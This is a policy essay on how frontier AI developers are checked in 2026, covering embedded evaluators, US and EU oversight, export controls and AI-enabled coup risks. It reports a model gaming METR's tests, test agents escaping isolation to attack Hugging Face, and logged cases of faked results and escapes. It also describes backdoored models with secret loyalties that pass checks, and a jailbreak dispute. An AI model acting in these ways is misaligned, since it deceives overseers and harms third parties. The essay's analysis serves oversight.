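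The retreats are easier to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels and promised to define each level before its models reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without defining the fourth as fully as promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but that policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests the original had promised. The third version of the policy went further and dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

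Other developers have similar histories:

- OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and published one weeks later. TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking a pledge made at an international summit. Google said it was meeting its commitments.
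- xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework, according to TechCrunch.

Revising such rules is defensible, because nobody in 2023 knew much about the models of 2026, and a company that could never change its policy would be stuck with its early mistakes. But companies didn't keep several of these promises just when keeping them would have delayed a product or used scarce computing power, which is when an outsider would most want them kept.

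Share sales add to the pressure because, for shareholders, a delayed model means delayed revenue. Anthropic has filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator, and Axios's September report on OpenAI's cyber rating described both companies as approaching stock-market listings. But investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, so claims about safety practices there carry more legal risk than claims in a blog post.

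### The terms on which evaluators enter

The obvious weakness in all this is that the company judges itself. As a remedy, Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer admit a standing team of embedded evaluators. The team would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, as the first of three steps towards a slower pace of development. OpenAI made a similar promise, and the White House Accord that six companies signed that month also called for outside evaluators or auditors.

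METR had already done much of the groundwork. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their best internal models. The harder negotiations were about what evaluators could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Such terms are difficult to settle because the same facts can be commercially valuable and relevant to risk. A new training method, for instance, might explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it is harder to control.

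In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work inside the company. It is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
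3. Those in the third have similar rights to publish, and access close to an employee's.

METR is so far the only organisation in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has first-tier access, which it is using to review the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on more limited terms than METR's.

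OpenAI had tried a smaller version in the summer with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. The evaluators found several flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The terms of the two arrangements differ considerably:

| | OpenAI pilot, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
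|---|---|---|
| People | Two, one from each organisation | Six, all from METR |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Office space, company laptops and roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can see |
| Main limits | The monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
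| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | METR's assessments, without Anthropic's approval |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can say so and object |

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it had in production, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October. The pilot gives good evidence that outsiders can find problems the company's own staff missed, but the public has only OpenAI's word for the repairs. The evaluators could have checked them on a second visit. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

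### What METR could and could not tell the public

Access has not made METR reluctant to criticise the developers that grant it. In May 2026, METR published a review concluding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the danger from automated AI research was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Without outside review, readers would have had little idea how weak the argument for Anthropic's conclusion was.

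METR's work on the next report exposed an important difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it told the public. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

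The public sentence was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed 1.97 from it. The difference also matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July may plausibly have crossed it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but disagreed with Anthropic's reading of the threshold, which outsiders could hardly have questioned from the public version alone.

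The same project showed how much an evaluator may have to leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

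Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also reasonable, since a detailed account of how to automate AI research would help everyone trying to do it. Still, the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement with few ways to test it, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

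Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued against this kind of outcome a few weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict is less useful than the evidence behind it. If evaluators publish the evidence, rival companies can copy what works, scientists with no stake in faster progress can reach their own conclusions, and readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will always require some redactions, but at Anthropic the redactions covered most of what mattered.

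#### A measurement that failed

Better access would not solve every problem. In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the software tasks a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task had ruled out.

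The result depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

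METR found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI reported incidents to METR, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But if a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might be safer or just better at hiding its misbehavior. METR says that conventional tests before release cannot distinguish these possibilities, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The need for such access is one of the best arguments for embedding evaluators. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve its post, and warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

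### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Checks that begin only when a product is nearly ready would have missed this model.

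OpenAI let outsiders investigate this serious failure earlier than it had to. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike and invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood to examine how the agents had behaved. In late August OpenAI released its own account, and the researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

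A company bent on concealment would not have given outside investigators the access that OpenAI did. It first offered them two days on its premises. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to their conclusions.

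OpenAI nevertheless barred the investigators from examining earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its contents. Because the transcripts were so long, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

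Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict that any invited investigator would face. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but US air-crash investigators don't face the same conflict, because an airline cannot refuse to let them in.

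METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 examples of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, such as faking results, escaping from a test environment or doing things their users did not want. Most developers could expect to need such an investigation eventually, but for now each developer decides whether to allow one.

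### Evaluators and bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators station inside large banks. Both are outsiders who have desks in the building, read internal documents and talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

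One weakness in the comparison is the number of evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures established over decades. Krell expects six researchers with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. The parts they don't reach could contain the worst problems. He still prefers having the six to having none, and regards them as a pilot. His objection is sound for any claim that Anthropic as a whole is safe. It is weaker for a narrow question such as how fast its models are improving, which a small team was able to answer in substantial part within a few months.

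The difference in authority is more serious. US bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, and their agencies can fine it, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives, whereas METR needs the company's invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. METR's leverage comes from publicity. It can publish an unwelcome finding, object to a redaction, or announce that its access has ended, any of which would embarrass a company that has made safety part of its reputation. Bank examiners mostly keep their findings confidential, so in this one respect METR offers the public more.

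The remaining doubts are about independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fees to survive. But METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

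The developers also choose their evaluators. Banks pay for much of their supervision too, but the fees are compulsory and banks cannot replace an examiner they dislike. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it has not become lenient, but another developer might choose an organisation less willing to disagree.

Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but thinks they already fall short of the employee-like access the companies promised, because protecting trade secrets turned out to be expensive and awkward. He also doubts that risk reports would restrain a developer that wanted to game them. Embedded evaluators can partly address this by comparing reports with internal records, but they help least with developers that never let them in.

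### Which claims evaluators can reach

Of the five claims in a breakthrough announcement, embedded evaluators are most useful for checking those about safety and omissions. To check safety, they can run the models, test the company's monitoring and find flaws in its arguments, though the GPT-5.6 Sol case shows that a model's behaviour can invalidate the measurement. To check for omissions, they can compare the company's public statements with its internal ones, as METR did with the factor of two. They cannot promise that nothing else is missing while some records remain off limits and six people have to choose what to read.

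Evaluators could also help show that a result is real or settle a dispute like the one over the CRISPR-like enzymes. But METR's published work at Anthropic has dealt with risk, not scientific credit.

Outside evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise about use, but not whether it will keep that promise in the future. An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that pretraining had not started early, or that researchers had waited 14 days before using a new model. If the board later decided to abandon both rules, the evaluator could tell the public but could not stop the board.

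METR's researchers are not at Anthropic to examine drug prices or supply contracts, so the promise that everyone will benefit is almost entirely outside their work.

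## The case for leaving the check to the developer's own government

The main reason for leaving the check to a developer's home government is that a government can send inspectors without the company's consent. METR, by contrast, can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. The home government of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI is the United States.

### What a state has that an invited evaluator lacks

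A legislature can require developers to report what they train and make it a crime to lie about it. Investigators can demand emails and training records, and courts can punish a company that refuses to hand them over. These powers are most useful against omissions, because hiding a document from a court may be a crime, while hiding it from an invited evaluator is at most a breach of contract.

Governments also know things that private testers don't. To judge whether a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon would work, a tester needs to know how to build one, and much of that information is classified. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal a model, and how safe the model is on a company's servers depends partly on who those groups are. Officials already handle trade secrets under laws that punish leaks, so developers have less reason to withhold evidence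 from them.

An evaluator can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but has no mandate to decide how much of that risk a country should accept for faster medical research. In a democracy, legislators can question the government officials who make that choice, courts can overrule them, and voters can replace the politicians who appointed them.

This is a strong case that a government could check a developer, but the US government has so far used few of these powers on frontier developers, and most of its system is voluntary for companies.

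### The American system in December 2026

CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, works by agreement with developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements also cover assessments after release and joint research. CAISI's leadership has been unsettled. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left the post of director within four days, reportedly under pressure, and Chris Fall replaced him.

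On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave other agencies a part in the process. It works in three steps:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
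3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also said the order was for models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, not for every new version.

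Since the classified test measures only hacking ability, the order might not cover the hypothetical tuberculosis company's model, no matter how dangerous its knowledge of biology is. The order also rules out using its provisions to require a licence for new models.

#### The unpublished framework

The details are in a framework that officials presented to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though neither condition is clearly defined. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch.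 A mixed group of officials then reviews them in high-security environments that log access in detail and limit use by the company's own staff.

The last provision could be valuable if it works as reported, because it would restrict a developer's internal use of a model during the review. But a review that starts just before launch would have missed the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

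The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. An American review could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but CAISI could still test the published model and warn people about it.

There is good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to see why the public cannot know which models the framework covers or who reviews them. Voters need at least that much information to hold officials responsible for the reviews. In September, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They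 accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that secrecy favoured the largest developers and left Congress to write a law without seeing the current rules.

#### The Accord's promises

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. On 3 December the White House announced dates for those commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

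| What each company promised in September | Date announced in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them hacking systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to make sure the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
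| An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports | "Will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of these is a legal duty. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that the companies are committed to them regardless. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Under the December timetable, companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. A careful auditor can still do useful work in that month, but will have to judge the controls against the company's own rules or write better ones.

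The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could spread good practice, but competitors who agree on how they develop products risk breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

Binding duties in the US come mainly from the states. According to Crowell & Moring, state laws now require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, which might help answer the question the Accord left open.

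### Proposals for binding rules

Several people who would have to obey a federal law have suggested what it should contain. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US securities industry's self-regulator. FINRA, a private non-profit funded largely by the brokers it supervises, writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI equivalent could pay enough to hire specialists who would otherwise work for developers, and update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law.

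But brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body without compulsory membership and a public supervisor would be much like the Accord, though with more staff.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same day as Trump's order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads the blueprint as a set of questions for Congress. The blueprint appeared alongside a bipartisan draft bill, so by early summer both a leading developer and some legislators were considering more than voluntary review.

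Amodei's proposal of 30 November has five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarise:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
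- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.
- If a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safety, the government could block its training or use.

This would cover internal models that the June order largely misses. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Otherwise, a company could treat a passed test as protection from lawsuits.

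Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and it was weaker on several of these points. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

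The standard for blocking a model may be the most important difference. Suppose tests showed that the tuberculosis model could also design a dangerous virus, but only forty company biologists had access to it. Under the leaked bill, government lawyers would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Under Amodei's later principles, they could point to a capability limit the model had exceeded and ask what the company had done about it. This stricter rule would stop more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, and someone would have to set the limit sensibly.

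Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a small rival, but that doesn't necessarily make the rules bad for the public. Trump objects that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei answers that tighter controls on chips, chip-making equipment and remote access to data centres would preserve the American lead and give developers time to be careful. His plan therefore depends on the US government tightening those controls while also regulating developers, both of which are difficult.

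### What the European Union can compel

The European Union already has binding powers over AI developers, although most frontier developers are not European. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A developer with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

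The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Bloomberg reported on the 4th. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The cases may show how far the law extends, because some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, European officials could punish faults in a product but not in the experiments that preceded it, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an experiment.

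European powers are also limited in practice. Threatening to close the EU market works on a company that wants to sell there, but an American developer can keep its best model in the US, and the US government can order it to, as it did in June.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one Anthropic model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong misuse protections, while Mythos 5 had some of those protections lifted and went to selected organisations for cybersecurity work. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days when the Commerce Department intervened. The US government's main interventions in who could use or test new models in 2026 were as follows:

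| Date | Action | Official or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model | National security, with no details in the letter |
| 25 June (reported) | White House offices ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first | Security, while officials build a testing system |
| 26 June | Commerce allows "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 | "Significant progress" in dealing with the risks |
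| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on Fable 5 | Work with Anthropic on "alignment" with US interests |
| September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI before US testing | To review the models and secure US systems first |

The June directive reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It published its account that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Trump administration used export law to require a licence for new models ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out creating a mandatory one.

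#### The security defence

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its misuse protections. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned them that researchers could use one to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) names Amazon among the companies that gave warnings, and says officials reportedly feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. If officials had good evidence for either concern, waiting for a full public process could have given attackers several more weeks.

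Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly after Anthropic failed to fix the problem, and that "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*). The company did have reasons to play down a flaw, since it had a popular new product and was planning a share sale. An embedded evaluator could not have taken the model offline.

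Anthropic disputed the facts, saying the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before release, testers including the US government and AISI had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's protections without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer can promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

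The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak could unlock, a question independent testers could have answered. But Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and officials have not published a technical case. Even after the Mythos decision, nobody outside knew what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The episode is good evidence that the US government can stop a model within hours, but outsiders had no way to find out whether it was right to do so.

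#### An awkward legal tool

Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreigners, so they were poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, but the directive restricted only foreign nationals. American users also lost access, but that was because of a technical difficulty at Anthropic.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mondaq reports that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

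Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A clear statute would also let officials act on a dangerous model without stretching a law written for something else, and it would settle who is in charge. The ban on Anthropic's models came from the Commerce Department and the request to OpenAI came from the White House, and KEYT reported that companies were unsure who was directing policy.

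OpenAI complied with the request about GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official later said the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. That may be true in a narrow legal sense, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. Any developer that now refuses a voluntary review has to consider whether a compulsory order might follow.

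### When the inspector is also a customer

A government that tests a powerful model may want to use it and to keep others from using it. The model best at breaking into computer networks is the most dangerous to release, but it is also the most useful to the NSA for spying on foreign networks. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models the government should see early.

If a review shows that a model can find flaws in widely used software, the NSA might keep some of those flaws for its own use instead of telling the software's makers. Soghoian raised the same suspicion about the secret cryptographic findings. The order partly addresses this by setting up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part, so the NSA would not be the only body that knew about the flaws. But outsiders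 cannot check whether every flaw reaches the clearinghouse.

The Defense Department had already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic wanted extra limits, contract talks broke down, and in March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, Wingrove and Metz report. The dispute does not prove that the June directive was retaliation, since the Commerce Department issued it and officials had a separate security concern. Still, a government that has recently fought a developer to loosen its restrictions is not a neutral judge of whether they are strong enough.

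The order in which customers regained access fits more than one explanation. More than 100 institutions, including major corporations and government agencies, got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, according to Engadget. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Giving a hacking tool to defenders first is sensible, but a government seeking an advantage for its own country would have chosen a very similar list. The return of Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 1 July counts against the idea that Washington meant to keep the technology for itself. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision by saying that the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported, and those interests are not always shared by everyone.

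One remedy would be to separate the testers from the agencies that want to use the models. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put a civilian-led body in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. That body would still need classified help to judge some dangers, and it would answer to the same president as the NSA. But its staff would have less to gain from a model's hacking abilities, and Congress could more easily question them in public.

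### The countries left out

British officials learned in September how much their checks depended on Washington. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations and, for the first time, did not let AISI test a model before release. Some officials in London suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic not to, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Later that month, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released more models, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American testers had finished with them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

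A senior US official said that this had been the policy with every new frontier model because "they're American companies" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). The administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing them with partners. A short delay is defensible on those grounds, since each additional organisation with early access is another place a model could leak from. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so the policy did not always deny AISI early access.

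But a model that can attack American hospitals can attack British ones too, and the delay gave only one country time to prepare. The delay also removed a second opinion. AISI had helped test Fable 5's protections before launch, and its later public report on OpenAI's Astra models described the flaws in its own test, whereas the NSA's test is classified. If American officials made a mistake or had a reason to understate a danger, an allied government with its own access would be among the few able to notice.

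Other governments had complained in June that the export directive punished allies. According to Minval Politika, the European Commission called security a shared problem and warned that US measures should not discriminate against partners. In August, Britain's Cabinet Office reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. He was confident in the agreement, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Narayan gave some of the credit to a summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. Britain could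 also offer the best-funded government testing institute in the world. A country like Zambia has no comparable institute, and its citizens cannot vote out the American officials who decide what they may use.

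## The case against control by any one company or government

Whether invited evaluators or a home government do the checking, a few people at the top of one organisation still control the most capable AI systems. Some critics think this is the main danger, even if those people are honest and competent. They base this view on how power has worked until now.

### Why rulers have needed other people

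Rulers depend on soldiers, police, tax officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. Companies depend on people too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days.

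The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegitimately, needs many people to cooperate.
2. Some of those people may refuse, and the fear of refusal deters attempts.
3. AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers would make their cooperation unnecessary.
4. Little would then restrain whoever controls the AI except their own intentions.

Good intentions are weak protection because people change their minds and leaders get replaced. A leader may also believe that taking control is the responsible thing to do, for instance to stop a more reckless rival.

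The second step is only sometimes true. Plenty of dictators have found enough willing soldiers, so AI would remove a check that was never reliable. The third step is further along in some jobs than in others. AI already does a good deal of research, but an army of machines needs factories, fuel and repairs, and no country is close to running one without people. For at least some years, anyone attempting a coup with AI would probably have to work through existing institutions.

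### Three ways to do without cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) set out the dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research non-profit Forethought. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. If a president replaces officials and soldiers with systems trained to obey whoever is at the top, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. They recommend that governments require such systems to follow the law, and that governments buy them from several independent suppliers so that one corrupted product cannot take over everything.

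Secret loyalties are harder to deal with. A company's leader, or a spy with access to its training systems, could train a model to behave normally during testing and later act for that person. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security check and then join a coup. If models help train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

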